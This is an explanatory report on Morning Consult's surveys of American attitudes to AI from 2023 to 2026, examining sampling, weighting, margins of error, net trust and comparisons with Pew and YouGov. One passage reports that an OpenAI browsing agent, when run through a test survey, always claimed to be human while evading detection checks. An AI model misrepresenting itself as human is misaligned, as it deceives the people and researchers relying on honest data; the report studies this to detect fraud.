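# Morning Consult's surveys of American attitudes to AI risk, trust and regulation, 2023–2025

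## How Morning Consult surveys people about AI

Morning Consult is an American polling and data company that surveys people online about brands, politics, the economy and technology. *Michael Ramlet*, a profile of its chief executive by the business school association AACSB, dates the company's founding to 2014. Morning Consult was polling Americans about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then it has asked which AI tools people use, whether they trust them, whether they see AI as a threat, and whether they want governments to regulate it.

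Business clients pay for the work by buying access to Morning Consult Intelligence, a platform that tracks daily how the public regards thousands of brands, and by ordering custom studies. Morning Consult (2025) reported $48 million in bookings for the last quarter of 2024. The published AI findings partly serve to advertise the paid data. For example, Morning Consult's *Always On* (2025), a newsletter issue on the growth of chatbots, invites readers to get in touch for access to the platform behind its numbers.

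### Four streams of data

Morning Consult uses the word "tracking" for several things, only some of which can show a trend. Showing a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample in each round of a repeated survey.

The National Tracking Poll is a series of separate polls, each of about 2,200 American adults. Despite the series title, the questions change from poll to poll. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) interviewed 2,203 adults on April 3–6, 2023, and asked about artificial general intelligence and a pause on AI development. Ten days later, *National Tracking Poll #2304076* (2023) asked 2,202 adults mostly about product labels and AI in marketing. Both polls asked how often people had used AI applications in the past month, but the second added the words "to the best of your knowledge" and changed "Bard" to "Google Bard". Its tables also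 list the question last, after dozens of items about AI, while the first poll's tables list it at the start. Earlier questions can influence later answers, so AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the rules of the American pollsters' professional association, require pollsters to publish any earlier material likely to do this.

Brand tracking runs every day and repeats its questions, so it gives the best trend lines. It has covered ChatGPT since the start of 2023, and in May 2024 Morning Consult added a question on how often people use AI chatbots of any kind. For the trust question, respondents say whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or choose "don't know / no opinion" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Morning Consult collects between 700 and 5,000 surveys per brand in each country every month.

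A separate monthly survey covers roughly 1,000 adults in each of 19 large markets, including the United States. Morning Consult's *Global Policy Outlook Series* (2025) uses it to report what people in those countries see as threats. Morning Consult regularly asks respondents how much of a threat AI poses to their own country and averages the answers into a score called the AI fear gauge. These data can also show a trend, although a single month's sample in one country is small. Morning Consult pooled three months of interviews for its early 2025 readings.

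Outside organizations also commission polls from Morning Consult. Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey, paid for Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 2,200 adults. The Washington AI Network, a policy forum, worked with the company on a survey of 1,501 adults, which it published as *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Most commissioned polls measure opinion only once, but Stevens commissioned a second survey, Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), which allowed a comparison across two years.

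### Who answers the questions

Morning Consult's respondents come from opt-in panels, made up of people who have signed up to take online surveys. According to the Wikipedia article *Morning Consult*, the company reaches them through several outside vendors. Gallup, which uses opt-in panels for some of its own work, explains that they recruit through online advertisements, customer lists such as those of airline loyalty programs, and professional membership lists. Most also let people join uninvited. Some vendors don't use a panel and instead send people who are already online directly to a survey. Nobody knows what chance any given American had of being sampled, and people without internet access had none. Vendors usually fill quotas as the interviews come in, and Pew Research Center found that most base them on some combination of age, gender and region.

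After the interviews, the pollster weights the responses, counting some respondents as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less, so that the sample matches census figures. Morning Consult (2024) gives the example of 100 respondents, 50 of them under 45, in a country where only 46% of adults are under 45. Each younger respondent gets a weight of 46/50, or 0.92, and each older one 54/50, or 1.08. Real surveys balance several traits at once, which in the April 2023 polls were age, gender, race, education and region, plus two combinations (gender by age, and race by education).

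Weighting reliably corrects a sample only for the traits used in the weighting. For national political polls, Morning Consult adds marital and parental status, home ownership and past presidential vote. It typically leaves out party identification because it shifts too much within a year to serve as a fixed target. It also typically leaves out income, which government surveys measure with over a dozen questions while pollsters use one.

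The April 2023 AI polls were not weighted by party or past vote, so their political makeup varied more than their demographics. The two polls had almost the same weighted number of white respondents (1,700 and 1,699) and the same number of adults aged 65 or over (487). But the number of Democrats rose from 918 to 1,007 in ten days, while the number of Republicans fell from 657 to 590. Among people who reported a 2020 presidential vote, Trump voters made up 40% in the first poll and 35% in the second, compared with 47% in the official result. Some people misreport their vote, which may explain part of the gap. Raising Trump voters to 47% in the first poll would lift the share who had not used AI in the past month only from 66.8% to 67.6%, but the shift would be larger on a question that split the parties sharply.

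Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, uses a probability panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there. Nearly every adult therefore has a chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) is based on answers from 11,201 members of this panel, called the American Trends Panel. Most people Pew invites decline. For a 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew reported a cumulative response rate, which counts everyone lost since the first invitation, of 3%. YouGov, a rival pollster, has for this reason referred to Pew's "so-called 'probability panel'". The objection has some force, because Pew knows how likely it is to invite an address but not how likely the person living there is to agree.

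YouGov's method falls between the two. Its panel is opt-in, but it chooses respondents from the panel by sample matching. For a January 2023 poll about ChatGPT, YouGov drew a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey, selected 1,000 similar members of its panel, and weighted their answers by 2020 vote, earlier party identification and other factors. The method relies on an assumption statisticians call ignorability, that among people who are alike on the matching traits, joining the panel is unrelated to how they would answer (YouGov 2024).

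Morning Consult's quotas and weights similarly assume that people who take online surveys resemble others of the same age, education and region. That assumption is harder to defend for questions about AI, because people who fill in online surveys for rewards probably spend more time online and may be more likely to have tried a chatbot. EMI Research Solutions, a sample vendor, found that reported ChatGPT use ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. That gap is large enough to take seriously, although EMI recommends blending panels and so has an interest in finding differences between them.

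### How accurate opt-in polls are

The most direct evidence on the accuracy of opt-in samples comes from Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each, three from probability panels and three from opt-in vendors. It then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government records and high-quality federal surveys. The opt-in samples differed from the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the probability panels by 2.6. The average opt-in error was 11.2 points among adults under 30 and 10.8 among Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 points for the probability panels in both groups.

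Pew attributes much of the error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and tend to say yes whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an earlier trap question, in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew also repeated a question from a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and found that 3% of that age group agreed on its own panel.

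Respondents who say yes to every question inflate estimates of anything rare, as regular use of AI tools was in early 2023. This is one possible explanation for the gap between Morning Consult's and Pew's figures on ChatGPT use. Estimates of common opinions should be less distorted.

Defenders of opt-in polling point first to its record in elections. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark (2024) that lax quality controls for younger respondents, since tightened, had produced the misleading antisemitism result, and that YouGov is competitive with anyone in election polling. Pew accepts that opt-in polls can do as well as others on elections. In Pew's benchmark test, two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the true 2020 turnout, while all three probability panels overshot by 8 or 9 points. MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of Measurements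 with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, cite an AAPOR task force's conclusion that opt-in samples had often performed well in electoral polling but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. Election pollsters can weight by the last result and learn from the next one, but polls of opinion about AI have no equivalent result to use.

A better reply, in some ways, is that Pew tested raw samples rather than finished polls. Pew applied its own weighting to all six samples and, Gallup notes, did not try to remove poor-quality responses. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, writing for the polling firm Verasight, put Pew's questions to Verasight's panel and reported more accurate results than any of Pew's opt-in samples produced, though they were evaluating their own product. Gallup's tests also found that quality varies a great deal between providers. Pew masked the names of its vendors,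 so its averages do not give an error rate for Morning Consult.

Morning Consult's *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* describes the company's use of digital fingerprinting to block duplicate respondents, checks on internet addresses and location, and attention checks. The company also had Operator, an OpenAI agent that can use a web browser, complete a test survey 100 times. Operator passed every attention check and always claimed to be human, but it pasted its text answers and connected from data centers. The company then searched a month of real interviews for such signs and found them in about 0.01%, over 90% of which its existing checks had already removed. The estimate dates from 2025 and covers one tool, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable agents available since.

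All of this affects estimates of levels more than estimates of trends. If an opt-in sample overstates AI use by five points in every wave, the change from one wave to the next is still about right, as long as the mix of vendors and the share of bogus respondents stay the same.

### What the margin of error covers

Both April 2023 polls give a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points. The figure comes from a standard formula:

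margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a certain answer. The multiplier 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that the result would fall within the margin of the true value in 95 of 100 such samples. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, where the margin is widest. For 2,203 people, the margin is 2.1 points. A crosstab, the table that breaks a result down by group, has wider margins because each group contains fewer people. For the 355 weekly AI users in the first April poll, the margin is 5.2 points. When comparing two waves, both have sampling error, so the margin for a single wave grows by a factor of √2. A change between two waves of 2,203 people has to exceed about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

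Weighting widens these margins because unequal weights make a sample less precise, as if it had fewer respondents. Statisticians measure this loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. Morning Consult reported a design effect of 1.38 for a 2024 poll in Pennsylvania. If the AI polls had a similar design effect, the margins would be as follows.

| Result | Formula alone | With a design effect of 1.38 |
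|---|---|---|
| All 2,203 adults | ±2.1 points | ±2.5 points |
| 355 weekly AI users | ±5.2 points | ±6.1 points |
| Change between two waves of 2,203 | ±3.0 points | ±3.5 points |

The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population is equally likely to take part. An opt-in sample does not meet that condition, and AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) states that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls, though AAPOR (2016) listed the same formula among four common ways of expressing their precision. The association's 2026 rules allow a precision figure for an opt-in poll only if the pollster defines it and describes the model behind it in detail. The short method notes on the April 2023 polls, which predate those rules, give the 2-point figure without describing a model.

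The formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for a sample of 5,000, but the opt-in samples in Pew's benchmark test missed by an average of 5.8 points. Dominitz and Manski (2024) have proposed that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that includes other sources of error. The margin of plus or minus 2 points for Morning Consult's polls is best treated as a minimum.

### Net trust

Morning Consult reports many of its trust findings as net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. If 45% of adults trust an AI company, 35% distrust it and 20% don't know, the company's net trust is +10 points. In its international surveys, Morning Consult counts "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "a little" and "not at all" as distrust, so a person who says they trust the technology industry "a little" lowers its net trust.

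Net trust is harder to interpret when many people answer "don't know". A little-known company with 30% trust, 20% distrust and 50% don't know also scores +10, although half the public has no view of it. Suppose the company becomes famous within a year and the figures change to 40%, 40% and 20%. Its net trust falls to zero, even though the share of people who trust it has risen by ten points. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, if the people who were previously undecided and formed a view split two to one against the company. Leaving out the "don't know" answers would raise the company's first score to +20 (60% against 40%). The AI fear gauge leaves them out, so it describes only people who gave an opinion.

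Net scores also have a larger margin of error than simple percentages. With 1,000 respondents, the formula gives a margin of about 3 points for a single percentage. The margin for the +10 in the first example is about 5.5 points, because chance affects both the share who trust and the share who distrust.

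## Awareness and use of ChatGPT and other AI tools

Survey questions about AI tools measure at least four things: whether people have heard of a tool, have ever used it, have used it in the past month, and use it daily. Each group is part of the one before it, so the percentages should shrink at every step. If one pollster finds more past-month users than another finds people who have ever tried the tool, their questions, samples or quality of answers must differ. Morning Consult's figures from early 2023 conflict with Pew's in this way, but its figures since 2024 mostly do not.

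### Who had heard of the tools

Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) found that 50% of American adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AI chatbots. The survey probably took place on February 17–19, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, because Morning Consult's *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias* reports those dates for a survey of 2,205 adults with the same figure for concern about accuracy.

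Other pollsters found similar levels of awareness. In late January, 46% of the adults YouGov surveyed had heard of ChatGPT, and by mid-March Pew Research Center (2023) put the figure at 57%. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) used a finer scale that month, and 38% said they had heard "a great deal" or "a good amount".

Awareness of the biggest brands has since become widespread. *Our Best Intel*, a 2026 Morning Consult client briefing, reports that about 85% of people had heard of ChatGPT, 75% of Gemini (Google's chatbot) and 39% of Claude (Anthropic's). But awareness is a poor guide to use, since only about 9% actively used Claude.

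Even surveys that use a probability panel can show implausible changes in awareness. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard of ChatGPT was 73% in July 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 80% in early 2025. The drop in early 2024 presumably came from something about the surveys, since millions of Americans are unlikely to have forgotten about ChatGPT within months.

### What people say they know

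Morning Consult's *The AI Frenzy Is Introducing Marketing Buzzwords That Consumers Don't Understand* (2023) found that consumers were not confident they understood several common AI terms.

Self-reported knowledge of AI changed little between the two polls that Morning Consult ran for Stevens Institute of Technology, one in September 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the other on April 25–27, 2023. In both, 47% of adults said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it. The share who had never heard of it went from 11% to 12%, which Morning Consult's slides mistakenly describe as "about one-fifth". The share who said they often interact with AI in everyday life went from 36% to 34%. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

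One possible reason is that people judge their knowledge against how much there seems to be to know, and ChatGPT made that seem like more. Another is that "AI" already covered facial recognition, self-driving cars and much else in 2021, so one new product did not change most people's answers. Answers to Pew's question about how often people interact with AI were also slow to change. The share answering several times a day or more was 28% in December 2022, 27% in August 2024 and 36% in February 2026.

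In the second Stevens poll, 6% of adults and 11% of millennials described themselves as experts on AI. Six percent of the adult population would be roughly 15 million people, which is a reason not to take such answers literally.

### How use has grown

Morning Consult has two main series on use. In its brand tracking, about 8% of adults used ChatGPT daily in February 2023 and 17% two years later. Morning Consult reports growth of a similar size in ChatGPT use at any frequency. The second series covers AI chatbots in general. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) puts use at 31% in May 2024 and 49% in April 2026, with daily and weekly users accounting for most of the increase. Use kept rising even after trust in AI companies began to slip in late 2025.

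Frequent users of AI have been mostly men. In Morning Consult's poll of April 3–6, 2023, men made up 71% of those who used AI at least weekly. Morning Consult's *Understanding the AI Super User* (2025) drew on 27,695 responses from daily users, collected between March 2024 and March 2025. Men almost certainly made up 67% of the daily users described in a Morning Consult article. The article states that 67% of men are daily users, compared with 33% of women, but those figures add up to exactly 100 and would make about half of all adults daily users. The article also reports that 63% of daily users say they are among the first to try new technology, compared with 30% of all adults.

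Morning Consult's *Consumers Use AI Tools Mostly for Fun, Not Work*, from around January 2024, seems to contain a similar error. It says millennials make up 19% of daily users, "the most of any generation". But if daily users are divided among five generations, the largest group must make up at least 20%. More likely, 19% of millennials used AI daily, compared with 13% in the April 2023 poll.

Using chatbots for work has become much more common. In March 2023, 11% of all adults told Pew they had used ChatGPT for entertainment and 5% for tasks at work. By February 2026, 25% used chatbots for fun, and 38% of employed adults, or about 22% of all adults, used them for work.

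### Why the 2023 figures were so high

In its poll of April 3–6, 2023, Morning Consult asked, "How often did you use any AI applications in the past month?", and gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples. Of respondents, 33% had used one at least once, 16% at least weekly and 7% at least daily. Just over half of those who had used one had done so only once or "a few times".

Pew had surveyed 10,701 adults on March 13–19 and found that 14% had ever used ChatGPT. Morning Consult found that more than twice that share had used AI within a single month.

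Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reported that two in three adults "have never used AI tools", but those adults had answered "never" to a question about only the past month. Some of them may have tried ChatGPT in December or January. At least 33% of the sample had therefore used an AI tool at some point, which is at least 19 points above Pew's figure.

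Pew's figure may be slightly low because Pew asked about only three purposes (entertainment, learning something new and, for people with jobs, tasks at work). It could have missed someone who had used ChatGPT only to write a letter. In July 2023, Pew simply asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and 18% said yes. Some of that four-point rise may come from the change in the question.

A bigger difference is that "any AI applications" covers more than ChatGPT. Other chatbots cannot explain much of the gap, though. Even in February 2026, when ChatGPT had many strong rivals, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 49% used any chatbot. The wider wording matters more if respondents also counted voice assistants, photo filters or shopping recommendations. Some probably did, since a third of adults in the Stevens poll that month said they often interact with AI.

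A later survey also suggests that broad wording raises reported use. Morning Consult's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a poll for the technology trade group CCIA, found that 45% of people aged 13 to 70 had used "AI digital services" in the past year. Morning Consult and Pew each found that about a third of adults used chatbots that year. Age explains part of the difference, since the CCIA poll included teenagers, 65% of whom had used such services, and left out people over 70.

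The sample is another likely cause, since online panels may attract heavy users of technology. An extreme example is a Bank of America survey of 1,100 internet users aged 18 to 55, which Fortune covered in June (2023). The survey found that 59% of respondents used ChatGPT, but the bank acknowledged that its sample leaned towards heavy internet users. A month later, Pew found that 33% of adults under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, and that the share was lower in every older group.

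Morning Consult's and Pew's figures also differed most, proportionally, among older people. In Morning Consult's April 2023 poll, 12% of adults aged 65 or over had used an AI application in the past month, while in July Pew found that 4% had ever used ChatGPT. Older people who regularly take online surveys are probably unusual for their age.

But opt-in samples do not always produce high figures. In YouGov's opt-in sample of January 2023, 6% of adults had used ChatGPT. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for March 1, 2023* (Rasmussen, 2023) reported 14% among registered voters in an online survey that February, the same as Pew's figure for all adults a month later. One difference is that YouGov asked about use only if people had said they had heard of ChatGPT, while Morning Consult asked everyone, so a respondent clicking at random in its survey had a good chance of being counted as a user.

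### Signs of careless answers

Some subgroup results in the April 2023 poll look strange. Of the 235 people Morning Consult labels "All Non-Christian", 18% reported using AI several times a day, compared with 5% of all adults and 1% of atheists. This group made up 11% of the sample but 40% of the people who reported such heavy use. In the same group, 52% said they had heard "a lot" about artificial general intelligence, compared with 18% of all adults.

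One possible explanation is careless answering. Someone who picks answers at random from a long list of religions will often land on a small one, and may also claim to use AI all day. This is an inference, because the tables do not show which respondents were careless. Another possible explanation is that members of minority religions are younger, more urban or better educated than average, since each of those traits went with heavier AI use in this poll.

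The group affects some results far more than others. Excluding it reduces the share of people who use AI several times a day by a third, from 4.8% to 3.2%. The share who used AI at all in the past month falls only from 33% to 29%, which is still twice Pew's figure.

A rough calculation shows how much carelessness could explain across the whole sample. Suppose that 8% of a sample always claim to use AI (the share who said yes to nearly everything in Pew's test of opt-in samples), and that 14% of the rest really do:

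measured use = 0.08 + (0.92 × 0.14) = 0.21

This adds seven points to the true figure, a little over a third of the gap. The wider question and the makeup of the panel would have to explain the rest, and the published data do not show how much each contributes.

The brand-tracking figure of 8% daily use in February 2023 is probably too high. Wording cannot explain it, because the question named ChatGPT. Pew found that 14% of adults had ever tried ChatGPT by March, so more than half of them would have been using it every day. In 2026, after three years of improvements, about half of Pew's chatbot users were daily users, and the share is unlikely to have been higher when ChatGPT was new.

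If the tracking overstated daily use by five points in both years, the true figures would be 3% and 12%, and daily use would have quadrupled rather than doubled.

### Do the pollsters agree on the trend?

The table compares the average growth of several series. One is from CivicScience, whose polls found that 5% of adults were using ChatGPT in December 2022 and 14% about ten months after ChatGPT's release. Another is from S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025), which surveys adults who use the internet.

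| Series | First reading | Last reading | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivicScience, ChatGPT users | 5% (Dec. 2022) | 14% (fall 2023) | about 1 |
| Morning Consult, daily ChatGPT use | 8% (Feb. 2023) | 17% (Feb. 2025) | 0.4 |
| Pew Research Center, ever used ChatGPT | 18% (July 2023) | 34% (Feb.–Mar. 2025) | 0.8 |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, generative AI tools | 24% (early 2024) | 46% (late 2025) | about 1 |
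| Laughlin, AI chatbots | 31% (May 2024) | 49% (Apr. 2026) | 0.8 |
| Pew Research Center, AI chatbots | 33% (Aug. 2024) | 49% (Feb. 2026) | 0.9 |

Daily use grew more slowly than use overall, as expected of a smaller group. The other series all rose by about one point a month. YouGov's 6% is a single reading, so it shows a starting level but no trend.

Morning Consult and Pew also agree closely on the level of chatbot use. Pew found 33% in August 2024 and 49% in February 2026. Morning Consult's figures for those months would have been about 33% and 47% if its series had risen steadily. The two may agree partly because both were now asking about chatbots, and partly because careless answers distort the results less now that use is common. In the calculation above, the same 8% of respondents would add only four points if true use were 49%.

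Until 2025, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had "ever used" it, and 23% of all adults had done so by early 2024. In 2026 it asked everyone which chatbots they "ever use", and 44% named ChatGPT. The new wording leaves out people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped, so the 2026 figure may understate the growth since 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that most of this growth came from people over 30. Use rose from 41% to 55% among those aged 30 to 49, but only from 58% to 61% among those under 30.

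One recent series, from Edison Research at SSRS (2026), does not fit the other results. It reported that 52% of adults used an AI chatbot weekly in February 2026 and 65% in May. The February figure is higher than the share Pew found using chatbots at all that month, and far above the 34% who told Pew they used one at least several times a week. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the SSRS panel as probability-based, so opt-in recruitment does not explain the difference.

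The jump between February and May is also too large to be chance. Edison Research at SSRS interviewed about 1,000 adults each time, so the margin of error for a change is roughly five points. Use may have accelerated that spring, but that would not explain the gap with Pew in February. A likelier cause is what people count as using AI. Edison tracks use of individual platforms, and people shown a list of names may remember tools they would not otherwise think of as chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 11 points more than said they used a chatbot.

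## Trust in AI, in the United States and abroad

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in the technology, in AI companies as a group, or in one brand such as Gemini. Morning Consult asks about all three. In spring 2026 the answers ranged from heavily negative for the technology to mildly positive for the average brand.

### AI companies in 2023

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, 38% of American adults trusted AI companies to do the right thing, 36% did not and 26% didn't know, according to Tech Brew's *US adults aren’t sure if they trust the AI industry*. The survey ran April 19–22 and sampled 2,212 adults, according to the Institute for Public Relations. Net trust, the share who trust minus the share who distrust, was +2 points, within its margin of error of about 3.6 points.

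Established technology companies did much better. In a separate Morning Consult survey, 52% of respondents trusted them and 24% did not.

Democrats trusted AI companies more than Republicans did, by 47% to 32%, with independents at 33%. If the poll had about as many Democrats and Republicans as Morning Consult's other polls that month, the margin of error for the gap between the parties is about five points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between generations was larger, with 48% of millennials trusting AI companies compared with 27% of baby boomers.

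### Growing distrust of the technology

On May 6, 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults how much they trust AI in general. Laughlin compares the answers with an earlier result labeled August 2025. The share who answered "do not trust at all" rose from 27% to 36%, while the share who answered "some" fell from 28% to 22%. The other two answers, "a lot" and "a little", barely changed.

The earlier reading is probably older than its label. Morning Consult's *AI Skeptics* (2025), published on August 25, reports the same 27%, but from interviews with 2,208 adults on May 16–18. If this is the same poll, the rise took twelve months rather than nine. The two sample sizes give the margin of error for the change:

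1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 2,208 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,048) = 0.034

The margin of error is 3.4 points, or 4.0 with the design effect of 1.38 that Morning Consult reported for its Pennsylvania poll. It would be 4.7 points if the 27% came from a separate August poll of 1,000 people. The nine-point rise exceeds all of these, so sampling error does not explain it, though a different mix of panel vendors could still account for part of it.

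Responses to another question in the same survey support the finding. The share who felt positively about AI fell from 44% to 37%, and the share who felt negatively rose from 27% to 37%. However, Morning Consult reported in a client briefing with data from spring 2026 that the share citing distrust as a barrier to using AI had stayed at about 26% over four months. The two results are compatible if most of the change came before 2026, or if people who lost trust kept using AI.

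Two readings a year apart also cannot show whether opinion moved steadily. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. With 1,000 respondents in each wave, the margin of error for a change in net favorability would be about eight points, so the ten-point rise may be partly noise.

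### Trust in named brands

Morning Consult has monthly data on trust in AI brands. Laughlin averages the net trust of ten brands: Gemini, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Character.AI, Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Apple Intelligence. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

Whether trust rose or fell depends on the starting month. The April 2026 average is higher than the January 2025 average but lower than that of April 2025, which must have been about 9.9, given the yearly changes Laughlin lists for each brand. Measuring from October gives the largest fall because October was the peak. Laughlin links the downturn to news of layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users in late 2025. The timing fits, but the data don't show whether the news caused the downturn.

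Gemini gained six points over the year. Anthropic and Apple Intelligence gained just over one point each, and the other seven brands fell, with xAI, Perplexity and Meta AI each down by five points or more. For a typical AI brand, the margin of error for a change between two months is about 2.5 points with the largest monthly samples (5,000 interviews) and 6.7 with the smallest (700). Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The average of the ten brands is less affected by chance because some of the errors cancel out.

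The average weights all companies equally, regardless of how well known they are, and excludes ChatGPT. In April 2026 ChatGPT had a net trust of 18.0 in the United States, about twice the score of its maker, OpenAI.

Most brands also have positive net trust, so it is not a sign of unusually high trust. Morning Consult ranks 198 product categories by the share of people who distrust a brand among those who have heard of it. AI has the tenth-highest distrust, at 25.5%, close to social media (25.4%) and below tobacco (32.2%). Counting only people who have heard of a brand makes a big difference for obscure ones. Only about 11% of all adults distrust xAI, but 37% of those who know it do.

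### Why brands score above zero when most people distrust AI

The headline of Laughlin's report is that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, yet the average AI brand has positive net trust. This is partly because Morning Consult's 63% distrust figure includes the 27% who trust AI "a little" as well as the 36% who do not trust it at all. AI's net trust is −26 by this count, but would be +28 if "a little" counted as trust. The brand question avoids this problem by offering "not much" instead, which is more clearly negative.

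The questions also cover different things. A person can believe that Google will behave decently and still doubt what a chatbot tells them. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, a May 2026 study of 302 adults, 67% found AI tools helpful and empowering, while 53% leaned toward seeing them as exploiting their data. Laughlin reports a net score of −14 for trust in AI companies "to use AI responsibly". This is not comparable with the +2 of April 2023, because the earlier question was about doing the right thing and did not mention AI use.

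For the average brand, 25% of adults express trust, 17% express distrust and 58% choose "don't know / no opinion". The general question about AI has no such undecided group, since its four answers add up to 100%. Leaving out the undecided would raise the average brand's net score from +8 to about +19, so their number alone does not explain why the score is positive. Their makeup matters more, because people who don't use AI are about 20 points more likely to have no view of a given brand and are probably warier of AI than users are.

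A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone without a view of the average brand formed one, and that they split 37% to 63%, as the public does on AI in general:

- trust: 0.25 + (0.58 × 0.37) = 0.46
- distrust: 0.17 + (0.58 × 0.63) = 0.54

Net trust would drop from +8 to about −7. The split is an assumption, but the example shows that a positive score for a little-known brand is weak evidence of how the whole public would judge it.

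Other pollsters' results vary with wording too. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% trusted AI "not much" or not at all, close to Morning Consult's 63%, but in a December 2025 YouGov survey, 41% expressed distrust. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks how much of the time people can trust the information AI generates, which concerns accuracy more than motives.

Laughlin's averages also differ between tables. For March and April 2026, the average is about 8 in the table of brands but 11.7 for all respondents in the table of demographic groups. The second table may cover a different set of brands, but adding ChatGPT to the first table's ten brands would raise the April average only to 9.4, which explains only part of the difference. Comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between the two.

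### How the parties traded places

By spring 2026, Republicans trusted AI brands more than Democrats did. In Laughlin's table of groups, net trust was 18.8 among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. The monthly chart shows a wider gap in April, with Republicans near 18 and Democrats at 7.4, down from above 12 in October. Laughlin calls the gap the widest in Morning Consult's tracking, but the published chart begins in January 2025, so the comparison excludes April 2023, when Democrats were more trusting by 15 points.

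The 2023 and 2026 questions differ, but surveys that kept their wording also show a shift. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* measures how much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. These changes canceled out, so the share for the whole public was 59% in both years.

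Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

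A likely cause is the change of president in January 2025. Axios (2026), reporting on a Harris Poll ranking of company reputations, suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap was one point for Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. If partisanship explains the answers, trust in AI companies could shift again when the other party wins the presidency.

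### Concern about AI since 2021

In its longest series on AI, Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the results in its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) with the age breakdown in its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Survey | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
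|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| Dec. 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July–Aug. 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| Aug. 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. The 2021 question also described what AI programs do, so the first row is slightly less comparable. Since August 2023 the total has hardly changed, though concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

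Pew's total rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be chance. Over almost the same twelve months, the share of Morning Consult's respondents with no trust in AI rose by nine points. Both results can be right, because someone who went from trusting AI a little to not trusting it at all may have been "more concerned than excited" all along, and Pew's question offers no stronger answer.

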